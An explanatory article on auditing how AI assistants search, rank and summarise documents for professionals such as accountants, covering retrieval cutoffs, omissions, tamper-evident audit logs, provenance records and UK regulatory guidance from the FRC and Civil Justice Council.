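# Auditing how AI tools filter and frame evidence in professional advice

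## How an AI assistant selects and words the evidence a professional sees

Accountants, lawyers, doctors, financial advisers and officials increasingly use AI assistants to search, rank or summarise material they have no time to read in full, or to draft text for them. These assistants are usually built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. The professional still signs the advice, but it rests on evidence that software selected and worded. A regulator, court or senior colleague who reviews the advice later may need to know what that selection contained and what it lacked. Auditing the assistant means finding this out from records of its work or by testing it.

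In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, issued guidance to firms that use language models when auditing company accounts. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator in the world.

### An invented case

Suppose an accountant must judge whether a company can keep trading for the next twelve months. The company has handed over 10,000 documents, including contracts, board minutes, forecasts, letters and emails. The assistant searches them all, passes 200 to its language model and writes a memo that cites 12. It concludes that the company can probably keep trading. Among the 9,800 documents that never reached the model is a letter from the bank giving notice that the company has defaulted on its loan. A default often entitles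 a bank to demand immediate repayment, so this letter may matter more than everything the memo cites. The memo contains no mention of the letter and gives the accountant no reason to look for it.

The candidate set is everything the assistant could have drawn on, in this case the 10,000 documents. Surfaced evidence is what the assistant quoted, cited or summarised for the accountant. The excluded set is the part of the candidate set that never reached her, here at least 9,800 documents. Another 188 are hard to classify because the model had them but the memo does not cite them, and she cannot tell whether they affected the wording.

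### From the question to the memo

The assistant cannot give the model everything, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers measure this limit, the context window, in tokens (words or pieces of words). The 800 PDF files in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a test of how people and AI systems search document collections, come to 12.2 million tokens. At that rate, the company's file would run to about 150 million tokens, and a window of a million would hold less than a hundredth of it. Most of the selection therefore happens before the model processes any of the text.

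The assistant's selection of evidence starts with the accountant's wording, since "Can this company keep trading?" and "Has any lender alleged a breach?" will bring back different documents. A vague request can also make the assistant's summary less useful. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who asks for a summary of a complex document without adding instructions. The tool may shorten every part by about the same amount, although some parts matter far more to the audit.

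The tool then turns the question into searches, often by rewriting it. In one example from OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, "What are the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials?" becomes "safety regulations for hazardous materials". The new version may well work better as a search, but it leaves out transport, which makes it a slightly different question. The reader will not see the change unless the developer has chosen to display it.

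The tool also searches passages rather than whole documents. It has already cut each file into pieces, 800 tokens long by default in OpenAI's system, and a cut can separate a sentence from the words a search needs to find it. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of the kind companies run and sorted its mistakes by the step that caused them. (Retrieval-augmented generation is a search followed by a model's answer.) When they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the passage with the answer because that passage only said "the country". Bankers' letters also use general terms in place of names, so the notice in the accountant's file might refer only to "the Borrower" and "the Facility".

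Next, many current tools rank the passages by meaning. They convert the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sort the passages by closeness to the question. This improves on matching words. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", OpenAI's guide shows a sentence about the first lunar landing scoring well above one about eating a moon cake, although the moon cake sentence shares more words with the question.

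Closeness of meaning is an imperfect guide, and the scores also reflect other features of a document. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that ranking models gave to pairs of documents that differed in only one respect, using 250 questions. Documents scored higher when they were shorter, had the relevant sentence at the top, repeated the name in the question, or spelled it exactly as the question did. When one document had all these advantages but lacked the answer, even the best models gave the higher score to the document containing the answer less than 10% of the time.

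Those were research models some years old, and newer ones may do better. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found that having a language model reword the question cut the average strength of these preferences by 54%, though the preferences stayed statistically significant in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and preference tested, down from 21. Most of these preferences would count against a default notice written in the bank's vocabulary on the third page of a long letter.

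Some of these problems would remain however much the models improved. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that the length of the list of numbers representing each document limits how many different sets of top results a search can return. In a large enough collection, there are some combinations of documents that no query will return together. A document can also be on topic without being useful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have done so. Those papers were no closer in topic to the research question than related papers the same scientists had looked at and rejected. A bank letter is very different from a paper that inspires research, but the accountant has a similar problem, because hundreds of documents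 about the company's finances resemble her question and one of them might settle it.

After ranking the passages, the tool gives the model only those above a cutoff. OpenAI's system returns ten passages by default and fifty at most, and a developer can add a minimum score, which, according to the guide, "may exclude some potentially useful ones". The model never sees a passage below the cutoff, however narrowly it misses. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the system was asked which of two defendants had received the longer prison sentence. The search found passages giving both sentences, but the one with the eight-year sentence fell below the cutoff, and the system answered that the other defendant's four-year sentence was longer. It did add that the material did not mention the first defendant's sentence, which could have alerted a careful reader.

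Newer assistants can search repeatedly. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Microsoft. In a single search, the model can try up to five rewordings and gets up to ten snippets for each. It then looks inside the promising documents and repeats the process if needed. On a benchmark with few right documents per question, the share of right documents ranked at the top rose from 8% with a single search to 50%. The system can still lose evidence. After fifteen rounds, the model must answer with whatever it has. When the accumulated text reaches 128,000 tokens, the model must summarise its progress and mark the sources worth keeping, and the software deletes the rest. Suresh and colleagues name questions that need many documents at once as the system's main weakness, and judging a year's trading usually requires many documents.

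Kim and colleagues found no benefit from repeated searching. Their search agents found 42% of the wanted papers in the top twenty results, compared with 48% for a good ranking model used once, because every new search used the same kind of ranking. Repeated searching seems to help when the missing document resembles something one would think to ask for.

The model then writes its answer, and it can state the material more firmly than the source does. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot, gave two models reference material and told them to answer only from it. This instruction removed most of the invented additions, and the errors that remained were mainly changes of strength. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no", and a test score that most programmes require became the score needed. Such changes were hard to judge consistently, both by hand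 and with the model Mohammadi used as a checker. In the accountant's case, a bank's statement that it would consider renewing an overdraft could become a statement that the overdraft will continue.

The reader makes the last selection. The accountant reads the memo, or only its first page, and perhaps opens three of the twelve citations. The FRC describes how this step can fail even when the tool's output is sound. A tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the leases it finds. The auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the contracts, so nobody checks them for other obligations.

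### Omission, distortion and framing

The FRC sorts the faults in a model's output into five kinds:

- hallucinations, which are information that the model has fabricated;
- omissions, where the output lacks something that should be in it;
- distortions, which misrepresent what the material means, what it implies or where its emphasis lies;
- faulty reasoning, meaning unsupported or illogical arguments and conclusions;
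- inconsistencies, either within an output or, without good reason, between one output and an earlier one.

Exclusion is a fact about the process, but calling an exclusion an omission is a judgment that the document should have been included. Nearly all exclusions are harmless. Most of the 9,800 documents that the model never received are presumably irrelevant, such as catering invoices, and mentioning them would make the memo worse. The default notice was both excluded and omitted. If it had been among the 200 documents the model received and the model had left it out of the memo, the accountant would have seen the same thing. But the cause would have been the summarising rather than the search, and a better search would not have helped.

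Framing is the wording, order and emphasis that an output gives its evidence, as distinct from the choice of evidence. It is not on the FRC's list, and it is not a fault in itself, since every memo has to put something first. If a forecast shows the company's cash lasting until the end of month eleven, "Cash covers eleven of the next twelve months" and "the company runs out of cash before the year is over" are both accurate, but the second will worry an accountant more. Framing that misrepresents the source is distortion, and people will disagree about where that begins. A reviewer who compares each sentence with its source can catch a claim about an overdraft that is more certain than the source, but will pass either sentence about the cash because both match the forecast.

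The FRC adds that information can change a little at each step until the final output is deficient, even when every component works as it should.

### Losses that leave no sign

The accountant can catch several of these faults by checking sources. A fabricated figure has no source, and an inflated claim goes beyond what its source supports. But the accountant has no citation to open for the missing notice.

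An assistant can also report that something did not happen when its sources simply don't mention it. When Leung and colleagues asked their system how much a company had raised in December 2018, it retrieved passages that covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and answered that the company had raised nothing. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set out when such a "no" is justified. If the evidence contains no sign of the thing in question, "no" follows only when the evidence is complete for the scope it covers and that scope includes everything the question asks about. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". For example, a full index of a conference can establish that no paper there had a certain phrase in its title. Twenty search results cannot, because they may miss papers, and a full index of the main track cannot, because it leaves out the rest of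 the conference.

The models Min and colleagues tested often treated partial evidence as complete, especially where the text only implied that it was partial. Under their rule, 200 documents that a search picked from 10,000 could never support the sentence "the company is not in default", though a complete file of the bank's letters might. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) argues that software should check the evidence for gaps before the model writes anything, because one cannot rely on the model to notice them.

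*KVMem* (2026) uses a line of algebra to show what can be lost when an assistant condenses its own working notes. If C is the condensing step, then because C loses information, there can be two different histories, H₁ and H₂, for which C(H₁) = C(H₂), and no later question about the difference between them can be answered from the condensed version. Similarly, the company's file with the default notice and an otherwise identical file without it could produce the same memo, word for word. The accountant could not tell from that memo which file she has, however closely she studied it.

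### The tool in general and the advice in particular

One response is to test the assistant thoroughly before anyone relies on it. The FRC expects firms to do something like this through a process it calls certification, in which a firm certifies a tool for a particular use. In the FRC's example of a tool that picks out risky contracts for testing, the auditor need not review the tool's verdict on each contract, and much of the firm's confidence comes from how the tool performed in trials. Such trials can show how often an assistant misses or rewords important information. If an assistant finds 95 of every 100 default notices in trials, that rate can help a firm decide whether to buy it, but it doesn't show whether a particular memo about a particular company has missed one.

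Nakrani (2026) observes in *AuditWeave*, a description of record-keeping software, that most monitoring products serve engineers who want to track a system's speed, cost and drift. A reviewer auditing one piece of advice instead starts with its conclusion and looks for the evidence behind it. That evidence is not always kept. *Assistants File Search*, OpenAI's manual for an older tool that the company scheduled for closure in August 2026, shows that developers received the text of retrieved passages only if their code requested it.

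Suppose the company fails within the year and a reviewer opens the accountant's file and finds a memo with twelve accurate citations. What record would the reviewer need to discover that the assistant had access to the bank's notice but never showed it to the accountant?

There are four broad views on how to audit the assistant's work. Some people would keep a record of everything it did, including each search and retrieved passage. Others would focus on the sources and have a named professional check them and take responsibility for the advice. A third group would test the work by sampling the documents the assistant left out and rerunning the task with something changed. A fourth would have the accountant write down her own view before and after reading the memo.

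## The case for recording everything the assistant did

Those who want a full trace of the assistant's work argue that much of what a reviewer needs exists only while the assistant is running. The accountant's memo and the company's 10,000 documents survive the session, but the reworded search, the order of the results and the cutoff may exist only in a computer's memory. If the software doesn't save them, nobody can look them up a year later. Some systems, such as Microsoft's repeated-search assistant, also delete material as they work.

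An auditor can't recover these facts from the documents alone, because the vendor may have changed the model since, the firm may have changed the assistant's settings, and a new search may not return the old results. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer. The bank's underwriters later tell the customer that the mortgage was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank must find out which version of the model was live that day, what standing instructions it had and who approved its release. In many organisations this information is scattered across engineers' tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

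Ojewale and colleagues would collect this evidence as it arises, in a single log that also records human decisions such as approvals and waivers. The bank would still have to interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice, but it wouldn't have to rely on their memories to establish which version of the assistant was running.

Tombs (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Evidence and the Dossier Space Experiment* that a court can test an expert's reasoning by questioning the expert, whereas the output of an AI system "resembles expert reasoning without an expert witness". If a junior colleague had searched the company's file, a reviewer could ask her which folders she opened and why she passed over the bank's letters. When an assistant does the search, the reviewer has to get this information from a log.

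### One entry in the log

Ojewale and colleagues give every entry in their log the same core fields. Here they are for one search in the accountant's case, with invented values:

| Field | Value for this search |
|---|---|
| Event ID | 0002 |
| Timestamp | 4 March 2026, 10:42:07 |
| System | Document assistant |
| Actor | Search component |
| Event type | Retrieval |
| Model ID | Ranking model, version 3.1 |
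| Dataset ID | Client file as loaded on 2 March |
| Deployment ID | The accountant's firm, UK installation |
| Details | Search wording; passages returned |
| Previous hash | 7c1e |
| Current hash | 40b9 |
| Signature | Optional |

A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of a text. The two hashes link the entry to its neighbours, as explained below.

Most of the fields record the circumstances of the search. The assistant's findings go under "details", but the scheme doesn't specify what that field must contain, so a developer could record only the search wording there and still comply. Ojewale and colleagues allow for "profiles" that add compulsory fields for a particular sector. A professional body could use one to require much fuller details from any assistant that its members rely on.

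For each exchange with a live model, Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software stores only hashes of the request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. They prefer this kind of summary data to full text because it exposes less personal information. However, while a hash can confirm that a surviving copy of the memo is genuine, nobody can use it to rebuild a lost memo. The software covers only part of their design, and they leave the question of how auditors would use such a log to future research.

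### From a conclusion back to its documents

A list of events in time order is awkward for someone who starts from one sentence in a memo. Nakrani therefore has each entry in AuditWeave name the earlier entries it depends on. The software has six types of entry:

- a source, which is a document or dataset;
- a retrieval, in which the system selects material to answer a query;
- a transformation, such as adding up monthly figures by quarter;
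- an inference, in which a model produces an output;
- a decision, meaning a conclusion or classification;
- an attestation, in which a person reviews and signs off an earlier entry.

Together the links form a provenance graph. If the memo states that the company's overdraft runs until next March, the reviewer can start at the decision entry for that conclusion and follow the links to the inference that produced it, then to the retrieval that supplied the model's material, and finally to the documents. Each source entry can hold a hash of the document instead of the document itself. If somebody has kept the overdraft letter, the reviewer can then use the hash to confirm that the copy now in the file is identical to the one the assistant used.

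How much this helps depends on how specific the developer makes the links. If the assistant writes the whole memo in one step from 200 documents, the graph connects every sentence of the memo to all 200. To trace the sentence about the overdraft to the one letter that supports it, an auditor would need software that records each claim separately and links it to a passage, and the passage to its document. Those links would usually come from the model's own citations, which may not reflect what shaped the answer.

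Tracing a conclusion back to its sources also misses anything that didn't contribute to it. Nakrani defines an entry's provenance as everything a reviewer can reach by following its links upstream. The default notice contributed nothing to the memo, so a reviewer could trace every sentence back and never find it.

A graph can still help to find omissions if the firm uses it differently. Let C be the candidate set and A(m) the set of documents that a reviewer can reach by walking back from the memo m. The documents that never reached the model are then

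C \ A(m),

meaning everything in C that is not in A(m). In the accountant's case this leaves 10,000 − 200 = 9,800 documents, one of which is the notice. The subtraction works only if somebody recorded C, that is, if the software made a source entry for every document when the firm loaded the file and not just for those that a search later returned. Nothing in AuditWeave prevents a firm from doing this, but its main display shows a conclusion and its ancestry, and the notice would appear in neither.

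### Detecting a changed entry

A reviewer who relies on a log also needs to know that nobody has tidied it up since. The usual safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, a change of one character gives a quite different one, and the designers of the function intend it to be practically impossible to find two texts with the same string. Each entry's hash covers both the entry's own content and the hash of the entry before it:

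h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

Here H is the hash function, event i is the content of entry i, and h(i) is the resulting hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software of Ojewale and colleagues uses the word "GENESIS" in its place. Real hashes in these systems are 64 characters long. With invented hashes of four characters, the accountant's session might look like this:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
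|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accountant asks "Can this company keep trading?" | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Search returns passages | 7c1e | 40b9 |
| 3 | Model writes memo | 40b9 | d52a |
| 4 | Accountant signs off memo | d52a | 1f86 |

Suppose the company fails, and someone at the firm changes the question in entry 1 to "Has any lender alleged a breach?" This would make the missing notice look like the software's fault alone. When a reviewer runs the check, the software recalculates entry 1's hash from the altered text and gets, say, 93b0. The stored hash is 7c1e, so the check fails at entry 1.

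A more careful forger would also replace the stored hash. Entry 1 would then pass the check, but entry 2 would fail because it still records 7c1e as the hash of entry 1. Correcting entry 2 would change its own hash and break the link to entry 3, so the forger would have to rewrite every later entry in the log.

Nakrani tested this on 2,000 new logs, editing an entry in 500, swapping two entries in another 500, deleting one in 500 and inserting a forged one in the rest. The check caught every change. Nakrani points out that the mathematics of the chain already guarantees this, so the trials only confirmed that the software works as designed. The protection takes little computing time, with each entry recorded in about 22 millionths of a second and a log of 100,000 entries checked in 1.2 seconds. None of the tests involved a reviewer trying to investigate a piece of advice, so they don't show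 whether the records AuditWeave protects would be useful.

Someone who controls the computer holding the log can defeat the check by recalculating every hash from the altered entry onwards, which produces a valid chain containing a false question. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because entries 1 to 3 form a valid chain without entry 4. Replaying a bare chain reveals the missing entries only if the reviewer knows from another source how many entries there should be or what the last hash was, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain would reveal a truncated log.

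Outside anchoring closes this gap. When the session ends, the firm sends the final hash, 1f86, to an independent body that records it with the date. If a forger later rebuilds or shortens the chain, it will end in a different hash. Nakrani leaves anchoring to future work, while Ojewale and colleagues offer it as an option. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) add in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* that the log and the outside service must not be under the same control, since an operator that ran both could show different histories to different people. Anchoring protects only what existed when the firm sent the hash. If the firm sends one hash at the end of each day, someone can rewrite the morning's entries at noon without leaving a trace.

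Even a well-anchored chain can't reveal events that the software never logged. If the assistant ran two searches and recorded one, the remaining entries would still link up, because the software numbers and hashes entries only as it writes them. The check also doesn't test whether an entry is true. If the software logs that it sent 200 documents to the model, but a length limit cut the material to 150 on the way, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. Nakrani accepts these limits and assumes that the software records events faithfully.

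A reviewer can detect missing entries only by comparing the log with a second record. In CHAP, people and programs sign the messages they send and keep their own copies, so a sender can show that a message is missing from the shared log. This could also work inside an assistant if the document store, the search service and the model provider each kept their own records. But if one company runs all three, the reviewer would only be comparing that company's own records.

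### Approvals, edits and reasons

A full trace should also include the accountant's part in the work. In CHAP, a protocol from the company Brightbeam AI, people and AI agents work through a shared coordinating program that checks and logs each message. When a person changes an AI draft, the log records the exact changes and the person's reason. It can also record whether the person reworded the same decision or replaced it with a different one. In one of the protocol's examples, a partner at a law firm finds that a contract limits liability to 12 months' fees when the client's status calls for 24. The partner corrects the figure and marks the change as a new decision.

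Shahid and colleagues also imagine a wealth-management firm where about two hundred advisers use an AI assistant to draft recommendations. Three months after one adviser leaves, a regulator begins to inspect the advice that fifty clients received over two years. Fifteen of those clients were hers. The regulator wants to know whether the firm's controls worked throughout the period, and a few sample files won't be enough to show that.

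Under CHAP, each piece of advice has an entry that links the AI's proposal to the adviser's signed approval and records which version of the firm's advice rules applied. In the sample entry, the adviser accepts a proposal to rebalance a client's investments but cuts the share in emerging markets from 12% to 9%, because the client had asked for this earlier in the year. The firm can answer the regulator by searching for all the adviser's approvals and sorting them by rule version.

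That search would show what she approved, when and under which rules, but not what material the assistant had used for its proposal or what it had missed. For that, a reviewer would need the proposal itself, which in CHAP can cite each search the assistant ran, with hashes of the inputs and outputs. The protocol lets each firm decide what these citations contain, and Shahid and colleagues say that it does not cover people who approve drafts without reading them. They have written two versions of the software, in different programming languages, and both pass the same technical tests. Comparative studies in real workplaces have not yet been done.

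A consensus statement from an international meeting on AI safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, recommends broader logging. Under its principle of auditability, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an AI agent decided and did, both during the work and afterwards. The statement recommends that developers record inputs, outputs, every use of a tool and the model's reasoning trace, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These recommendations are guidance drawn from existing practice, so they can't be tested in a trial as a working system could. The value of a reasoning trace also depends on how faithfully it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

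Tombs goes further and wants the rules of the analysis set before it begins. His "Dossier Space" is a working environment for legal evidence in which written instructions set out the task's purpose, scope, sources and standards. The software hashes each document on entry and gives the AI system only a copy or a numerical representation of it. The system records its observations, methods and results alongside the evidence as it works, so that another professional can retrace and challenge its steps. An auditor could also export the system's reasons for including each item.

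Nobody has yet shown that this works. In April 2026, Tombs proposed a pilot on a simulated case and asked for volunteers, but he had not yet chosen an AI platform. In *The AI Ground is Moving* (July 2026), he still called Dossier Space an "emerging" concept and reported no results.

All these schemes concentrate on what the assistant used. AuditWeave records the passages that a search returned. CHAP can cite the output of a search, which is the list of what it found. The Singapore statement mentions rejected plans but not rejected documents, and Tombs asks for reasons for including an item but not for leaving one out. A firm could follow any of them carefully and keep a complete, authentic record in which the bank's default notice never appears.

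### How systematic reviews record exclusions

Researchers already record what they leave out of systematic reviews. In these reviews, they try to find and assess all the research on a question using a method fixed in advance, and readers need to know how they narrowed thousands of search results to a handful of studies. Under PRISMA, a widely used reporting standard, a review should include a flow diagram showing the number of records at each stage.

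*AI-driven assessment of over-scanning in chest CT*, a review of research on scans that cover more of the body than they need to, gives a small example:

| Stage | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Records found in five databases | – | 94 |
| Duplicates | 43 | 51 |
| Irrelevant, judging by title and abstract | 41 | 10 |
| Off the question or not using AI, judging by full text | 5 | 5 |

A reader can see that the review uses 5 of 51 studies and that the reviewers excluded most of the others based on their titles and abstracts. Anyone who suspects the reviewers were too strict knows which stage to examine.

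Reviewers now hand some of this screening to AI, and *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, Moenck and colleagues, 2025) proposes additions to PRISMA to cover it. The proposed flow diagram has separate boxes for records that an AI system excluded and records that people excluded, with reasons. The standard diagram already has a place for "automation tools", but that can mean anything from a program that removes duplicates to a model that judges relevance, and the new diagram separates the two. Holst and colleagues also ask reviewers to publish the full instructions they gave a language model, the thresholds of any screening tool, and the share of the AI's decisions that a person checked.

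Holst and colleagues built the checklist from existing guidelines for medical AI research. They present it as a starting point and have not yet put it through a formal expert consensus process or tested it with users. Cochrane, known for its reviews of medical evidence, has joined other organisations in supporting a set of recommendations called RAISE. In their joint statement, these organisations also say they expect reviewers to report their use of AI openly. The third version of RAISE came out in March 2026, according to the UBC Wiki.

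The accountant's assistant could produce a similar diagram:

| Stage | Removed by AI | Removed by a person | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents loaded | – | – | 10,000 |
| Ranked below the cutoff | 9,800 | 0 | 200 |
| Sent to the model but not cited | 188 | 0 | 12 |

This is already more than she learned from the memo. She would learn that software had set aside 98% of the file and that no person had checked any of those documents. She might reasonably decide to look at some of them herself before signing.

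A systematic review's flow diagram gives only counts, though, and "9,800 documents ranked below the cutoff" would be accurate whether or not one of them was a default notice. To be useful in an investigation, the record would have to list each excluded document.

The reasons for exclusion also differ. A reviewer who excludes an abstract as irrelevant has compared it with a written criterion, but a ranking model applies no such criterion and excludes the bank's letter only because 200 other documents scored higher. A firm could get fuller reasons by having a language model read every document and answer a set question, such as whether it bears on the company's ability to pay its debts. This would require 10,000 judgements instead of one search, and the reasons would be text the model wrote about its own decision.

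### Finding the bank's letter in the log

Suppose the firm did keep everything. After the company fails, the bank produces its copy of the default notice, and a reviewer sets out to discover what became of the letter in the assistant's hands. She follows it through the stages in order and notes where it drops out:

| What the reviewer finds | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|
| The letter is not on the list of loaded files | The company withheld it, or the loading failed |
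| It is on the list but has no searchable text | The software could not read it, perhaps because of a poor scan |
| Its best passage ranked below the cutoff | The ranking model, the wording of the search or the cutoff |
| The model received it but the memo omits it | The model's summarising |
| The memo mentions it | The accountant's reading of the memo |

To tell these apart, the reviewer needs a list of every file the firm loaded, with hashes, so she can match the bank's copy to the firm's. If the copies differ, for example because one is a scan, she will have to match them by eye. She also needs to know how the software split each file into passages, since the search ranks passages, not whole letters. For each search, she needs the exact wording after any rewriting, the version of the ranking model, the cutoff, and the position and score of every passage, including those below the cutoff.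 Finally, she needs the text the model received.

An ordinary log is most likely to lack the positions and scores of documents below the cutoff. Without them, the reviewer can tell that the search left the letter out, because it was in the file and the model never received it, but she can't tell whether it ranked 201st or 9,000th. A slightly looser cutoff would have included it at 201st. A rank of 9,000th would mean that the search had hardly connected the letter with the question, and the accountant's wording or the ranking model would deserve a closer look.

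Recording the missing positions and scores would take only a few megabytes per search, since the company's 150 million tokens come to nearly 190,000 passages of 800 tokens each. But many search engines save time by never scoring most of the collection, so most passages have no score to record. The firm would then have to keep the index, the ranking model and the search wording exactly as they were, so that someone could work out the letter's position later. If the assistant searches repeatedly, the firm needs a separate ranking for each search, because the letter might come 340th for "ability to continue trading" and 12th for "notice of default". If the assistant never tried the second search, a reviewer could at least see that from the log.

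The reviewer can do all this because she has the bank's letter and knows what to look up. On the day the accountant signed the memo, the same log would have listed 9,800 documents below the cutoff, with nothing to distinguish the letter from the catering invoices around it.

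## The case for checking the sources and holding a named professional responsible

Even a complete log would not have warned the accountant before she signed, so some regulators and lawyers would audit the advice itself and care much less about how it was drafted. Someone would check every claim against its source, and a qualified person would be responsible for the result. If the memo says the overdraft runs until next March, the checker would compare that date with the overdraft letter, regardless of whether the assistant, a trainee or the accountant wrote the sentence.

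Clients lose money because advice is wrong, and an accurate record of how a memo was produced doesn't correct its errors. Checking sources works with any tool and needs no help from the vendor. Professionals have also managed without such records of each other's searches. A partner who relies on a trainee's research expects to see the documents behind it, but doesn't ask for a list of every file the trainee looked at and didn't use. The partner can question the trainee afterwards, which, as Tombs rightly points out, is impossible with an AI system. But few partners would accept the trainee's recollection in place of the documents.

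If the accountant has two days for the memo and spends half a day saving and annotating search results, she has half a day less to read the loan agreement. Signing the memo gives her a strong reason to read the agreement properly, and it gives the client someone to hold to account.

### What audit firms write down

The UK's audit regulator took roughly this line in June 2025, when it advised firms on how to document AI tools. In the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), the paperwork falls into two parts. The firm keeps a central record of each tool, and the team on a particular audit adds what is specific to its own work:

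| Subject | Central record | File for one audit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and the broad type of technology | A brief explanation, and what the tool contributed |
| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The version of the tool and model used |
| Data and settings | Sources of any data for training or testing the tool | Any settings the team changed, and the data or prompts it entered |
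| Suitability | Conditions for using the tool | How this audit met them, and how the team made sure its input data was complete and accurate |
| Reliability | How the firm governs and tests the tool | Evidence of approval for this audit |
| Results | Training on how to interpret outputs and avoid trusting them too readily | How the team used the output to reach its conclusion |

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of this information the FRC expects to find in the central record. A firm that buys a tool and can't learn how the vendor developed it can rely on an independent assurance report instead. If the vendor updates the tool continuously, without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures the tool remains suitable.

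A team that runs a tool several times can choose to document the key aspects of every run or only the last. That choice could matter a great deal, because an earlier run may have given a less welcome answer.

Checking sources reduces the paperwork further. The FRC gives the example of a team that uses a language model to research a client's business environment while assessing the risks of the audit. If the team checks all the outputs against the cited sources, it may reasonably document less about the tool, because the use of AI is then less relevant. The file may not need to mention tools that don't carry out audit procedures, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods, unless an experienced auditor would need that information to understand the basis for the audit report.

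The FRC wants documentation to be proportionate because too much "can divert time and resource" from work that would improve the audit more, but it gives no measurements to support this. Its guidance adds no new obligations to the existing auditing and quality-management standards.

If the accountant were the company's auditor, a file that followed this guidance would contain her question, "Can this company keep trading?", the version of the assistant, and an explanation of how she had made sure the 10,000 documents were complete. The guidance doesn't call for recording the reworded search, the ranking or the cutoff. Her input was complete and her output will match its sources, even though the assistant dropped the bank's letter in between.

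### Reading the minutes as well as the summary

In its guidance of March 2026, the FRC works through an example in which following up the citations isn't enough. An imaginary firm builds a tool that summarises the minutes of a client's board meetings, so that auditors can spot risks sooner. The firm takes considerable trouble over it:

1. The software cuts the minutes into sections with fixed labels, so that the model can cite them accurately.
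2. The model summarises each meeting separately.
3. It then reviews all the minutes together, looking for themes that emerge only over the whole period.
4. Finally, it combines the results into one summary.

Prewritten instructions require the model to include matters whose relevance is unclear, add nothing that isn't in the minutes, and cite the section that supports each part of the summary. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors.

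The auditor must still read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She studies the cited sections more closely where the summary conflicts with what she knew of the company or affects her assessment of the risks. The firm has considered dropping the full reading, but judges that it is a more efficient way to gain confidence than building a more elaborate system. Such a system could in theory produce summaries reliable enough to make the reading unnecessary, but the firm is very unsure whether current models could do this consistently. Because a person will read the minutes, the firm can also approve a tool that makes more mistakes than it would otherwise accept.

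The tool saves the auditor less time than one might expect, but it helps her concentrate on the important passages and may pick out something she would have missed. In the audit file, she briefly notes that she used it to focus her review, how the output informed any further work, and what she concluded about the minutes. The check itself is thorough. If the board had discussed the default notice in March, an auditor who followed this method could find the discussion even if the summary left it out.

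The FRC stresses in a factsheet on the same guidance that the firm and the partner in charge of the audit keep full responsibility for the audit's quality. The FRC drew up the guidance through a working group that included representatives of eight audit firms. These firms know the work well and would have to pay for any extra record-keeping.

### Lawyers, witnesses and experts

Courts face a similar choice about how much to ask of people who file documents. In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which reviews civil justice in England and Wales, published a consultation paper called *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. It proposed asking more for some documents than for others.

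Lawyers write statements of case, which set out a party's claim or defence, and skeleton arguments, which outline its legal arguments. The Council proposed that these documents should need no declaration about AI, provided each names a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. Courts can already punish a lawyer who relies on invented cases, with measures ranging from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

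The Civil Justice Council had practical reasons for stopping there. As AI spreads through ordinary legal software, it will become hard to tell when a lawyer has used it, and a declaration could lead to more questions and delays. Naming the tool might also suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software. Some American judges have taken the opposite view. A 2025 order by Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires anyone who uses generative AI for a filing to identify the tool and the passages it produced, and to certify that every citation is accurate.

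Witness statements for trial are different because they should be in the witness's own words. The Council proposed that the lawyer declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Comparing the statement with its source would help little, since the source is the witness's memory. Unless the lawyer keeps notes or a recording of the interview, a reader can't tell whether "I think he knew" has become "he knew".

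Under the Civil Justice Council's proposals, experts could use AI but would have to identify the tools and explain what they used them for, except for administrative tasks such as transcription. The Council cited a survey of 525 expert witnesses in which 20% of respondents had used AI in that role, and a Minnesota case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally submitted misinformation.

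The final report came out in October 2026 with 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The working group again left lawyers' own documents to their existing professional duties and rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name their tools. The law firm Reed Smith describes a June update in which the Council found a strong consensus for this position. Carolino (2026) reports in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the working group also decided against making parties ask permission to use AI.

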